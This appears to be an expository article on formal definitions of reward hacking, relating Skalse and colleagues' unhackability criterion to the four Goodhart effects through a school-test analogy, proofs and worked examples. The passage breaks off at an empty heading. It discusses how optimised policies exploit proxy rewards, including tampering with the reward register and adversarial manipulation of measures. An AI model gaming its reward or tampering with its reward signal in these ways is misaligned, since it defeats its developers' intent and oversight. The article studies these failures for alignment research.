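# Formal definitions of reward hacking and the four kinds of Goodhart's law

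## What are the four kinds of Goodhart effect, and what does a definition of reward hacking define?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers can seldom write down the true reward, which would capture exactly what they want, so they train the program on an imperfect substitute, the proxy reward, and hope the two stay close. Reward hacking occurs when the program does well by the proxy reward and badly by the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proposed the first formal definition of the term. One of its examples is a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

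Outside machine learning, the same problem is called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them to control something. Most people now know a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither wording explains why the measure fails. In December 2017, Scott Garrabrant proposed in a post called "Goodhart Taxonomy" that at least four different mechanisms lie behind the law. David Manheim then helped him write the idea up as a paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2018). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) names the four effects regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, and gives small mathematical models of most of them.

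Those models come from statistics and regulation, while the formal definitions of reward hacking use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. Checking whether a definition covers a given effect therefore requires translating between the two. A school test can serve as an example for both. A school authority wants pupils to understand mathematics but cannot observe their understanding directly, so it relies on their marks in a yearly test. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also uses exams as an example. Knowledge and exam results normally go together, until the incentive to do well grows strong enough that some students cheat.

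### Rewards, policies and occupancy

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a teacher preparing a class for a test, the state might be what the class has mastered and how many weeks remain, and the actions might be explaining a new topic or drilling old test papers. The true reward R(s, a) is the understanding that a week of action a adds in state s, and the proxy reward R̃(s, a) is the number of marks it adds.

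A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return J(π) is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten weeks away counts for about a third as much as the same reward today. Replacing R with R̃ gives the proxy return, J̃(π).

The other quantity that the formal work relies on is the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each pair of a state and an action:

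η(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

Return is a simple function of it. The expected reward in week t is the sum, over all pairs, of R(s, a) times the probability of being at that pair in week t. Multiply by γᵗ, add up the weeks, and collect everything that multiplies the same R(s, a). What collects there is exactly η(s, a), so

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) η(s, a),

with the sum running over all pairs. In other words, return is linear in occupancy. Take the crudest version of the teacher's year, with a single state, two actions and γ = 0.9, so that the discounted weeks add up to 10. A teacher who explains 70% of the time has an occupancy of 7 for explaining and 3 for drilling. Say explaining is worth 2 in understanding and 1 in marks, and drilling 1 in understanding and 3 in marks. The true return is then 7 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 17 and the proxy return is 7 × 1 + 3 ×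 3 = 16. A teacher who only drills gets a true return of 10 and a proxy return of 30.

(Return is not in general linear in the policy's own probabilities. What the teacher does in the first week changes which states the class can reach in the fifth, so the probabilities multiply along the way. This is why the theory prefers to work with occupancies.)

Linearity makes it possible to describe policies and rewards geometrically. Karwowski and colleagues explain that the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a convex solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a corner that lies furthest in that direction corresponds to an optimal policy. The true reward and the proxy are two such directions, and several of the formal criteria for safe optimisation amount to statements about how they relate.

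### The four effects

Manheim and Garrabrant use a simpler setup, without time steps or policies. A regulator cares about a goal G but can only act on a metric M, each of which assigns a number to every state of some system. The regulator sets a threshold c and admits only the states where M is at or above c. In the school example, the states could be pupils, with the authority awarding scholarships to everyone at or above a certain mark. They call it a Goodhart effect when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the metric to collapse.

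The regressional effect needs nothing more than an imperfect measure. Its model is

M = G + noise,

with normally distributed noise. Pupils with very high marks tend to be good at mathematics and also to have had a lucky day, so selecting on marks selects partly for luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the shortfall when goal and noise are independent and both normal:

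E[G | M = m] = mean(G) + (m − mean(G) − mean(noise)) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

If understanding has mean 60 and variance 100 on the test's own scale, and luck has mean zero and variance 25, the ratio of understanding's variance to the score's variance is 100/125 = 0.8. A pupil who scores 85 has an expected understanding of 60 + 25 × 0.8 = 80, and one who scores 95 has 88. The authority overrates the first pupil by five marks and the second by seven, but it is still right to prefer the second.

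Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that a Bayesian estimate, which shrinks each score toward the typical value as the formula above does, is no longer predictably too high. It need not pick better pupils, though, because it uses the same information, and its accuracy depends on its assumptions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the effect is very weak when the noise is normally distributed but potentially harmful when extreme errors are more common.

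Extremal effects have a different source. Here selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can come about. One is model insufficiency, which they write as

M = G(s) + G′(s),

where G′ is most naturally read as a systematic error that was small in the region somebody originally looked at. Suppose the authority studied pupils scoring between 50 and 70 and concluded that marks equal understanding. Suppose also that understanding is really M − 0.02 (M − 60)². In the range that the authority studied, the mistake never exceeds two marks. At 85 marks understanding peaks at 72.5, and a pupil with full marks has only 68, perhaps because the last fifteen marks take long evenings of exam technique that would have been better spent on mathematics. More data from the top of the range, or a more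 flexible curve, would have caught this.

The other way is a change of regime:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a.

The authority may know exactly how marks relate to understanding below the boundary a and still go wrong above it. Perhaps careless slips make ordinary scripts understate understanding by 2 points (x = 2), while nearly everybody above 90 has memorised old papers, so their marks overstate it by 25 (y = −25). Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating, and warns that weak optimisation may give no sign that the relationship will change under stronger optimisation.

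So far the authority has only chosen among pupils as it found them. Causal Goodhart effects arise when it changes something. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three cases, which differ in where the regulator intervenes in the causal structure.

- Shared cause. Reading ability, X, raises both marks and understanding. If marks are X plus one independent error and understanding is X plus another, with variances of 100 for X and 25 for each error, the two correlate at 0.8. Now the authority brings every pupil up to the same excellent level of reading. Marks and understanding both go up, but all that varies from pupil to pupil is the errors, and the correlation falls to zero. The intervention did good, and any further selection on marks is worthless.
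- Intermediary. Understanding lets a pupil write out the steps of a solution, and the written steps earn the marks. If the authority hands everyone a card with the steps on it, marks rise and no longer depend on understanding, which stays where it was.
- Metric manipulation. Somebody changes the marks in the register.

The causal effect depends on the regulator intervening, and it can occur even when the regulator has made no mistake. The regulator may have known exactly how marks depended on understanding before its intervention changed that dependence. If the regulator has the causal structure wrong but only selects, Manheim and Garrabrant class the result as a regressional or extremal effect, not a causal one.

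Adversarial effects need a second party with goals of its own, and Manheim and Garrabrant again separate two situations. In what they call adversarial misalignment, nobody has given the other party an incentive, but it knows which measure the regulator will use. Their model for this, named after Campbell's law (the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that using an indicator for decisions corrupts it), can be written

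M = G + X, N = H · X,

where M and G are the regulator's metric and goal, and N and H are those of the other party. Let the authority adopt whichever textbooks produce the highest marks. G is what a book teaches, X is whatever it adds to marks merely by matching the format of the test, and H is the publisher's profit per copy. The publisher brings out the books for which profit times format-matching is high. If profit is independent of X, the covariance between H and N equals the mean of X times the variance of H, which is zero as long as X averages zero. Once the authority keeps only high-scoring books, the surviving books have a high X on average and the covariance turns positive. The publisher's choice criterion was no guide to profit before the authority started selecting, and became one because the authority did.

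In the other situation, the regulator creates the incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call the results cobra effects, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. The agent's goal changes from H to H + M. Suppose the authority pays teachers a bonus for marks. In the normal cobra effect, a teacher changes some cause of the marks that used to be constant. For example, every school used to allow sixty minutes for the test, and the teacher quietly allows seventy-five. In the non-causal version, the teacher only selects who takes the test, for instance by encouraging weak pupils to stay at home that day. The school's average then no longer measures what it used to, although no pupil has changed.

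*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category, partly because an adversary can use any of the other three effects. *Embedded Agency* says that as optimisation gets stronger, the effects tend to appear in roughly this order: regressional, causal, extremal and then adversarial. A method that has handled the early effects may therefore not yet have been exposed to the later ones.

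### What a definition of reward hacking applies to

"Reward hacking" can describe several different things. Informally, it means behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose, as when a student copies someone else's homework (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). Skalse and colleagues apply the term to a pair of reward functions, a proxy and the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the two functions rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders, whether or not anyone has trained a policy. Karwowski and colleagues measure how far the true return has fallen from its peak by the end of a path of increasing optimisation.

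The taxonomy sorts the causes of a broken statistical relationship, while the definitions of reward hacking concern an actual or possible loss in true return. The two often occur together, but the school example includes Goodhart effects without a loss. With normal noise, marks are a looser guide to understanding than they appear, yet choosing the higher mark is never a mistake in expectation. After the reading programme, the correlation was gone and every pupil was better off. A proxy can also be hackable without a Goodhart effect. If the proxy is the true reward with its sign flipped, every improvement in one is a deterioration in the other, so the pair is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. But there was never a useful relationship to collapse, so there is no Goodhart effect under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. Karwowski and colleagues make much the same distinction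 when they treat Goodhart's law as the special case of reward gaming in which optimisation helps at first and does damage later.

A definition of reward hacking can reasonably leave out a Goodhart effect that did no harm in the case at hand.

### From regulators to reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues have already carried the four effects over into reinforcement learning once, for language models trained against a fixed reward model (a network that scores answers in place of a human judge). In their experiments a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then pushed language models toward answers with high proxy scores. Gold scores first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of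 the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial model, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution over answers has moved, they found that the curve

gold score = d (α − β log d)

fitted reinforcement learning well. Their reading is that the α term reflects the regressional effect and that β, which eventually drags the score down, is mostly extremal. They expect causal effects to look much like regressional ones in such data, and did not expect adversarial effects at all, since they judged their GPT-3-based models too weak for adversarial strategies. This is an interpretation of fitted curves, and the experiments do not isolate the effects from one another. It also settles, mostly without comment, three matters on which somebody else could reasonably have decided otherwise.

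#### Does the noise stay put?

"Measure equals goal plus noise" can mean two things in a Markov decision process. The noise may belong to the state and action: R̃(s, a) = R(s, a) + Z(s, a), with Z drawn once before training and never again. The error of a learned reward model is like this, and so is a mistake in the answer key of a test, which pays the same wrong answer every time. The difference between proxy return and true return is then

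J̃(π) − J(π) = Σ Z(s, a) η(s, a),

and it depends on where the policy goes. Take independent errors with variance σ² and γ = 0.9, so that occupancies add up to 10. A policy that spreads itself evenly over 25 pairs has an occupancy of 0.4 at each, and the variance of the difference is 25 × 0.4² σ² = 4σ². A policy that spends all its time at one pair has a variance of 100σ². For the varied policy the errors largely cancel, whereas a policy that has found one overpaid activity collects its error in full every week, and a training procedure that maximises the proxy will tend to favour such policies.

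The environment may instead draw fresh noise at every visit to a state. If that noise has mean zero in every state, it contributes nothing to any policy's expected return, and J̃ equals J exactly. A regressional effect can still arise if someone estimates returns from a few trial runs and picks the highest estimate, because averaging over n runs only divides the variance by n. Luck affected the scholarship example in this way, since each pupil sat the test once. But this effect comes from the estimates, so a definition based on expected return doesn't capture it. Skalse and colleagues, for example, allow random rewards in their general setting but then reduce every reward to a fixed number for each state and action.

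Manheim and Garrabrant's metric is a function of the state, which supports the fixed reading. But their "state" is the whole item that the regulator accepts or rejects. Its nearest counterpart in reinforcement learning is an entire policy, or one complete run of it, not a single state of the decision process.

#### Where does selection end and intervention begin?

Manheim and Garrabrant attribute the regressional and extremal effects to selection, and the causal effect to intervention. This distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, because a policy's return is by definition what happens when the policy acts, and so always involves intervention.

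One can treat policies as the items being selected. Training then selects among them by proxy return, and J and J̃ already account for every consequence of a policy's actions, so no separate intervention remains that could break the link between the two. Handing out solution cards is one more candidate policy for the teacher, with a high proxy return and a low true return. On this reading, the causal effect has no special status and appears, if at all, as a pair of policies that J and J̃ rank in opposite orders.

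Another approach is to ask where the belief in the proxy came from. Usually someone observed that when a base policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning, produced episodes with high proxy reward, those episodes were also good. Training then changes the behaviour that produced that correlation. This is much closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant mean by intervening, and it keeps the causal Goodhart effect distinct from the other kinds. In the school example, last year's pupils who wrote out neat solutions understood the material, but this year every pupil has a card, so a neat solution is no longer good evidence of understanding.

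When a model rambles, the effect can be extremal or causal, and the rambling alone isn't enough to tell which. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of both. If longer answers really were better in the training data but stop being better beyond some length, the effect is extremal. If length and quality went together only because informative answers tend to be long, it is causal.

Algorithms differ in how closely they resemble pure selection. In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much like the scholarship committee. Reinforcement learning changes the model step by step. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial model for the same gain, but that the two methods look fairly similar when gold score is plotted against proxy score. This similarity is only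 weak evidence that the distinction matters little in practice, because in their set-up an answer receives a score and has no other effect. An intervention can break much more in an environment where actions have lasting consequences.

The question remains open. *Selection vs Control* argues that searching through candidates for a high scorer and controlling a process as it runs are very different types of concept. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, name causality as a central question in formalising the law.

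#### Is the trained agent a tool or a teacher on a bonus?

Manheim and Garrabrant note in a footnote that a teacher who alters grades is a case of metric manipulation if the teacher is the regulator, and a different case if the teacher is an agent regulated by someone else. The same ambiguity applies to every trained policy. If the developer is the regulator and the policy is an instrument, then the developer has done whatever the policy does to the measure, and the failure is regressional, extremal or causal. The same failure is a cobra effect, and counts as adversarial, if the policy is an agent and the reward is its incentive.

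In the cobra formula, the agent's goal after the incentive is H + M, where H is its prior goal. If H = 0, the agent maximises M, just as a tool would, so the two descriptions predict the same behaviour and differ only in their labels. With some other H, the agent may give up marks for something it wants more, or behave differently once it has reason to think that nobody is counting marks. A definition that uses only R and R̃ does not include H.

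Gao and colleagues use "adversarial" in yet another sense, for effects that occur when the policy actively manipulates the proxy, which depends on its capability. Manheim and Garrabrant's sense requires a difference in goals but not much capability, since a teacher can easily add fifteen minutes to a test. *Embedded Agency* adds that the distinction between tool and agent may not last, because a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some candidates that follow adversarial strategies, even if no one put an adversary there. Whether the policy counts as a tool or an agent, the environment may contain other agents, such as publishers and pupils, who respond to the measure for their own reasons.

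### Three possible verdicts

Below, a criterion is a formal condition on a proxy, or on a policy trained on it, that is meant to identify safe optimisation. A criterion can relate to a Goodhart effect in three ways.

It *rules out* the effect if meeting the criterion prevents it. A developer would like to know this before training. If the authority could show that no way of teaching raises marks while lowering understanding, it could pay its bonuses without worrying about solution cards.

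A definition *counts* an effect if the effect violates its criterion, so someone who applies the definition to a finished case will find hacking there. If every instance of an effect violates the criterion, then meeting the criterion rules the effect out, and counting the effect is equivalent to ruling it out. The two verdicts differ when some instances of the effect are harmless. For example, a criterion that forbids losses of true return counts the solution cards if they crowd out teaching but does not count the reading programme, although both broke the correlation between marks and understanding. The verdicts can also differ in timing, since some criteria apply to a proxy in advance and others only to a policy that already exists.

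A criterion *cannot express* the effect if its model has no place for it. For example, a model with one policy, one environment and two fixed rewards doesn't include a publisher who chooses textbooks after learning how the authority will judge them. A criterion based on that model may classify a proxy as safe even when such a publisher exists. This result is easy to mistake for evidence that the effect is absent, because the criterion is not violated whether the effect is absent or the model leaves it out.

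No published work seems to go through the formal definitions one by one and identify which of the four effects each covers. Most of the verdicts therefore have to be worked out from the definitions, whose authors might not accept every one. Each verdict also depends on the choices above. For example, a criterion stated in expected returns cannot express zero-mean noise if the environment redraws it at every visit, but can if a reward model has fixed it in place.

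## Which Goodhart effects does unhackability rule out?

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking by nothing but the order in which two reward functions rank policies. They take an environment, meaning everything in a Markov decision process except the reward, and a set Π of policies. Under their Definition 1, the true reward R and the proxy R̃ are hackable, relative to that environment and that set, if Π contains two policies π and π′ with

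J̃(π) > J̃(π′) and J(π) < J(π′).

In the school example, π and π′ are a reversed pair because π earns more marks but π′ produces more understanding. If Π contains no reversed pair, R and R̃ are unhackable, so no switch between policies in Π can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

Both inequalities are strict, so ties don't count against a proxy. If a school authority gives every pupil full marks, for example, its measure is unhackable. The marks don't favour any way of teaching, so understanding can decline without affecting them. Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial on Π if every policy in Π has the same return, and they call two rewards equivalent if both rank the policies in Π in the same order. A pair is clearly unhackable if one reward is trivial or the two are equivalent. The paper's main question is whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

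The definition is also symmetric. Swapping π and π′ in the condition above has the same effect as swapping R and R̃, so the definition does not depend on which reward is the proxy. That is odd for a definition of hacking, where one reward represents what people want and the other is only a proxy for it. Skalse and colleagues admit that the symmetry is counterintuitive, and they return to it when discussing their doubts about the definition.

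### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Suppose a teacher can spend each week on one of three activities. There is a single state and γ = 0.9, so occupancies add up to 10.

| Activity | Understanding per week (R) | Marks per week (R̃) |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 3 | 3 |
| Open-ended problems | 2 | 1 |
| Films | 0 | 0 |

The test undervalues open-ended problems, but marks rank the three activities correctly. A teacher who maximised marks would only explain, which is also best for understanding. The pair is still hackable. A teacher who sets problems every week has a true return of 20 and a proxy return of 10. A teacher who tosses a coin each week to choose between explaining and showing a film has a true return of 15 and a proxy return of 15. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises marks but reduces understanding.

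We can find such pairs by comparing a policy with mixtures of the best and worst policies. Explaining all the time is best under both rewards, and showing films all the time is worst under both, so mixtures of the two cover every return in between. A year of problems scores the same on understanding as a mixture with two thirds explaining, but the same on marks as a mixture with only one third. Any mixture with a share of explaining between those two therefore scores higher than the problems on marks and lower on understanding. Skalse and colleagues use this argument for policies that can remember the past, since such a policy can toss a coin once at the start and stick to the outcome. Policies that look only at the current state can't do that in general, so the result needs a different proof for them.

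By Theorem 1, if Π contains an open set of policies, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on Π are equivalent on Π. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, every small enough change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The following proof slightly rearranges the original.

1. *Return is linear in occupancy.* If a change of policy shifts the occupancies by a vector v, the true return changes by R·v (the sum of R(s, a) v(s, a) over all pairs) and the proxy return by R̃·v. It makes no difference where the shift starts.
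2. *An open set leaves room to move in every direction.* A policy in an open set gives every action some probability, so it visits every state that the environment allows it to reach. One can then recover the policy from its occupancies, by dividing η(s, a) by the total occupancy of s. Different policies in the set therefore have different occupancies, and a theorem from topology (invariance of domain) implies that these occupancies form an open set as well. There are |S|(|A| − 1) independent directions to move in, since the total occupancy of each state has to match the discounted flow into it. In the teacher's case there are two.
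3. *Two rewards that are not equivalent disagree along some direction.* Let r and r̃ be the components of R and R̃ along the possible directions. Neither is zero, because neither reward is trivial. If r̃ were a positive multiple of r, then J̃ would be the same multiple of J plus a constant, and the rewards would be equivalent. So r and r̃ point in different directions. Scale each to length 1, call the results u and ũ, and let v = ũ − u. Then

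   ũ·v = 1 − ũ·u > 0 and u·v = u·ũ − 1 < 0,

   because the product of two different vectors of length 1 is always less than 1. Moving along v raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.
4. *A small step that way gives a reversed pair.* Start from any policy in the open set and shift its occupancies by a small enough multiple of v. Some other policy in the set has exactly the new occupancies, with a higher proxy return and a lower true return.

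In the teacher's case, one such direction is to spend two fewer weeks on problems, one more on explaining and one more on films. This raises marks by 1 and lowers understanding by 1. A teacher with occupancies of 4 for explaining, 4 for problems and 2 for films has a true return of 20 and a proxy return of 16. Half a step in this direction changes her occupancies to 4.5, 3 and 2.5, which lowers her true return to 19.5 and raises her proxy return to 16.5.

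The proof makes no assumption about how the environment works, and it holds however small the disagreement between the rewards is. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem using gradients. If changing a policy in some direction raises one return and lowers the other, a small step in that direction gives a reversed pair. If no such direction exists anywhere, the two returns rank all policies the same way. This version also covers an agent that has the right reward but trains in an inaccurate simulation, where the original argument fails because return is not linear in the transition probabilities.

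So the only informative unhackable proxies are those that order all policies exactly as the true reward does. They can still differ from it in other ways, for example by doubling every reward, or by paying the teacher 0.9 Φ for bringing the class into some state and taking back Φ a week later, which cancels out when γ = 0.9. But a proxy that ignores one thing of value is hackable, even if it gets everything else right. In the abstract of the conference version, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), the result is stronger: one of the two rewards must be constant. This omits the equivalent pairs that the theorem allows.

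Corollary 1 applies the theorem to the set of all policies of this kind, which contains an open set, for example all policies close to the one that picks every action with equal probability. Corollary 2 applies it to two smaller sets, meant to exclude policies that no sensible training would produce. One contains the near-optimal policies, whose return is within ε of the best, for any ε above 0. The other contains the near-deterministic policies, which in every state take some action with probability at least δ, for any δ below 1. Both sets contain an open set. If we mix a little randomness into an optimal policy that never randomises, small further changes to its probabilities keep its return within ε of the best and still leave one action in each state with probability at least δ.

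In the teacher example, a teacher who explains 97% of the time and sets problems for the other 3% has a true return of 29.7 and a proxy return of 29.4. One who explains 98.5% of the time and shows films for the rest has 29.55 on both. Both are within 0.6 of the highest possible marks and explain at least 97% of the time, yet their order by marks is the reverse of their order by understanding. The same reasoning applies to the set of policies within a small distance of a base policy that gives every action some probability. Staying close to the base policy limits the loss from a reversal but does not remove the reversals. Only sets with no volume in this sense, such as finite ones, can have other unhackable pairs.

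### Regressional effects

Unhackability rules out any effect that would produce a reversed pair. Hardly any proxy is unhackable, though, so it matters more which effects make a proxy hackable and which never appear as reversed pairs. Skalse and colleagues cite the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe but don't test the definition against them, so the conclusions below are derived from the definition.

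If a reward model's errors Z stay the same throughout training, its proxy reward is R̃ = R + Z. R and R̃ are unhackable only if the errors happen to leave the order of all policies unchanged. When the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the policy can change in at least two directions, the probability of that is zero. The pair is therefore hackable under Definition 1 whether the largest error is 0.01 marks a week or 500 times that. At 0.01, the errors can raise one teacher's proxy return by at most 0.1 and lower another's by at most 0.1, so choosing the teacher with the higher proxy return loses at most 0.2 in true return, out of a possible 30.

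If the environment instead redraws mean-zero noise at every visit, the noise drops out of expected returns, so the pair is unhackable however large the noise is. A developer who judges policies by a few trial runs may still pick the wrong one, but the definition cannot express this because its model contains no estimates.

A proxy can also overestimate returns without changing the ranking of policies, as in the scholarship example. A reward model that inflates every reward by 25%, R̃ = 1.25 R, is equivalent to the true reward, but when the proxy return is 30, the true return is 24. Unhackability neither rules out this error nor counts it as hacking, because the criterion uses only the order of the returns, even though the formal model includes their values. The error is harmless to someone choosing between two policies, but not to someone deciding whether the better one is good enough to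 deploy.

### Extremal effects

Suppose instead that explaining earns 3 marks and problems earn 2, the same as their worth in understanding, while films earn 4, perhaps because they show last year's answers. If teachers have so far only explained and set problems, marks have matched understanding perfectly in every class observed. But a teacher who maximises marks will show only films, with a proxy return of 40 and a true return of 0.

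Unhackability rules out failures like this because Definition 1 covers every policy in Π, including those nobody has tried, and gives no special weight to the region where people first came to trust the proxy. If a pair is unhackable on the set of all policies, more marks never come with less understanding, even in unexplored regions.

This protection has two limits. First, the model has to contain the region in question. If the authority leaves films out of the list of actions, R and R̃ are identical, so the pair is unhackable. Second, whoever applies the definition has to know the true reward where nobody has observed it. If the authority fills in the missing values of R by extending the relationship it has already observed, it will find no problem with its proxy.

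A verdict of "hackable" does not show where the failure occurs or how large it is. The marks in the original table (3, 1 and 0) are hackable, but a teacher who maximises them still teaches as well as possible, whereas maximising marks of 3, 2 and 4, which are also hackable, leads the teacher to teach nothing. The verdict also does not show whether a reversal occurs near present practice or only under extreme optimisation, which is what someone worried about extremal effects would most like to know. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also calls the binary notion restrictive, on the grounds that small and rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

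### Causal effects

The solution cards from the school example raised marks without changing understanding. This is not a reversed pair, because the true returns are tied, but a small change makes it one. Suppose the cards add 5 to the proxy return, and the teacher also explains slightly less, which lowers both returns by 0.1. Marks are still up by 4.9, but understanding is down by 0.1. Whenever a policy can raise the proxy return without raising the true one, some nearby policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one, provided that Π contains the nearby policies.

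The same is true of the causal version of Gao and colleagues' answer-length example. A policy that only writes longer answers doesn't form a reversed pair with the original policy, but one that writes longer and slightly worse answers does.

A causal effect doesn't always create a reversed pair. The reading programme, for example, raised marks and understanding together, so it creates none. Definition 1 includes no correlations or base policy, so it can't be used to detect that an old relationship has broken down, only whether some policy in Π gains on the proxy and loses on the true reward. This is an advantage if the aim is to avoid losses. But the definition doesn't help a developer find out why a pair is hackable, because a reversed pair that comes from cards looks just like one that comes from an error in the answer key.

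Tampering is harder to place. Suppose the authority has defined marks as exactly what the class has understood that week, so that R̃ = R. A teacher spends her first week breaking into the register and altering it to record 5 marks every week from then on, whatever she does. She then shows films. With γ = 0.9, the later weeks have a combined weight of 9, so she gets 45 from the altered register. An honest teacher can get at most 30. If the state records whether someone has altered the register, the proxy reward can be 5 and the true reward 0 in the altered states, and the two teachers form a reversed pair.

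If the state has no such entry, a week of films is the same state and action whether the register is intact or altered. A reward function must therefore give both cases the same value, and the authority wrote down 0. In this model R̃ still equals R and the pair is unhackable, yet the teacher collects her 45. Treating the break-in as an action and penalising it would not repair the model, because the teacher would go on benefiting from the altered register in weeks that look like any others.

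Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and remark that a reward function could in principle prohibit all of it if the state captures its effects. For a trained AI system, though, tampering may involve sensors, the memory that stores the reward signal, or other hardware. Few models of a task include the computer that runs it. Unhackability therefore rules out tampering only as far as the modeller has foreseen the ways of doing it. (Models with a separate, corruptible reward channel approach the problem differently.)

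### Adversarial effects

When the adversary is the trained agent, any exploit counts as hacking, because Definition 1 covers every policy in Π, regardless of what produced it or what goal the agent has. The agent's prior goal H from the cobra model is therefore irrelevant. If the rewards are equivalent, a teacher who cares about something other than marks can still neglect her class, but the marks will then fall too.

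Unhackability also holds regardless of the agent's ability, because Π already contains the policies that a more capable agent would find. By contrast, Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy actively, so we can't determine what a strong model would do just by observing weak ones. The limits on tampering still apply to unhackability, and the agent may be better than the modeller at finding tricks that the state does not record.

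Unhackability does not rule out effects that arise when another party responds to the choice of proxy. Definition 1 evaluates both rewards in one fixed environment, with a single rule for how states change. That rule can describe a publisher with settled habits, or one who reacts to what teachers do, provided that the state records whatever the publisher reacts to. But the publisher in the Campbell's law model chooses which books to bring out after learning that the authority will judge by marks. The environment therefore depends on the choice of proxy, and Definition 1 cannot express this dependence. As a result, a proxy that is unhackable in the environment the authority studied can become hackable once the authority announces it and the publisher responds.

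An authority that could predict the publishers' response could include it in the environment and apply the definition to the result, but the difficulty would then lie entirely in the prediction. Even a slightly wrong prediction is unsafe by this standard. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and compares two environments that differ in how states change. On any policy set that contains an open set, the two environments rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they order all the policies identically or one of them makes every policy equally good. An authority that evaluates policies as if the publishers had not reacted should therefore expect to rank some pairs in the wrong order, even if its reward is perfect.

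### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" but defend it as an important starting point for further theory. They argue that nobody can predict training well enough to say which policies it will pass through. Reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are far from optimal, and better optimisation can change behaviour suddenly. They mention a simulated running robot that started cartwheeling and exceeded earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator. Considering every pair of policies is therefore a cautious default, and a proxy that meets the definition is safe under any method that only ever moves to a higher proxy return.

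Their main misgiving is the definition's symmetry. Suppose the proxy rewards a robot for washing dishes. A policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty forms a reversed pair with one that washes them, which makes the proxy hackable. But the robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so nothing is lost in practice when training favors the dishwashing policy.

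Two obvious repairs don't work. The first is to consider only sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises, but every reversed pair, taken in the right order, is already such a sequence. The second is to restrict Π to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, but Corollary 2 applies there too. Ignoring every policy with a low proxy return and a high true return would also be a mistake, because some of these policies are simple and training may find them early. The developers would then see good behaviour, come to trust the proxy, and watch the true return fall as training continues. Distinguishing this case from the dishes case requires knowing how likely training is to reach each policy, and Definition 1 doesn't include those probabilities.

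Because unhackability is such a strict condition, calling a proxy "hackable" conveys little information. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which other researchers built imperfect proxies by hand and found hacking in five of nine settings. If Theorem 1 is a fair guide to those settings, all nine proxies were hackable unless one happened to be equivalent to the true reward, so the label could not have distinguished the five settings with hacking from the four without it. The paper concludes that learned rewards "are almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized", which is not quite consistent with its earlier remark that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The earlier remark is right, as the example of the teacher who maximises marks of 3, 1 and 0 shows. The paper's practical advice, to use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting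 and validate the policy before deploying it, does not depend on the stronger claim.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats Definition 1 as canonical and calls it particularly strict, but in one proof applies it to just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the proxy. If the reference is a teacher who divides her time equally between explaining and problems, marks of 3, 1 and 0 now pass. The teacher who maximises these marks only explains, and she beats the reference on both marks (30 against 20) and understanding (30 against 25). Marks of 3, 2 and 4 fail, because the teacher who maximises them only shows films, which earns 40 marks against the reference's 25 but produces no understanding. A developer would want these results, but they depend on knowing which policy training will end with. Skalse and colleagues adopted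 the strict definition because nobody can count on knowing that.

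## What do weaker forms of unhackability let through?

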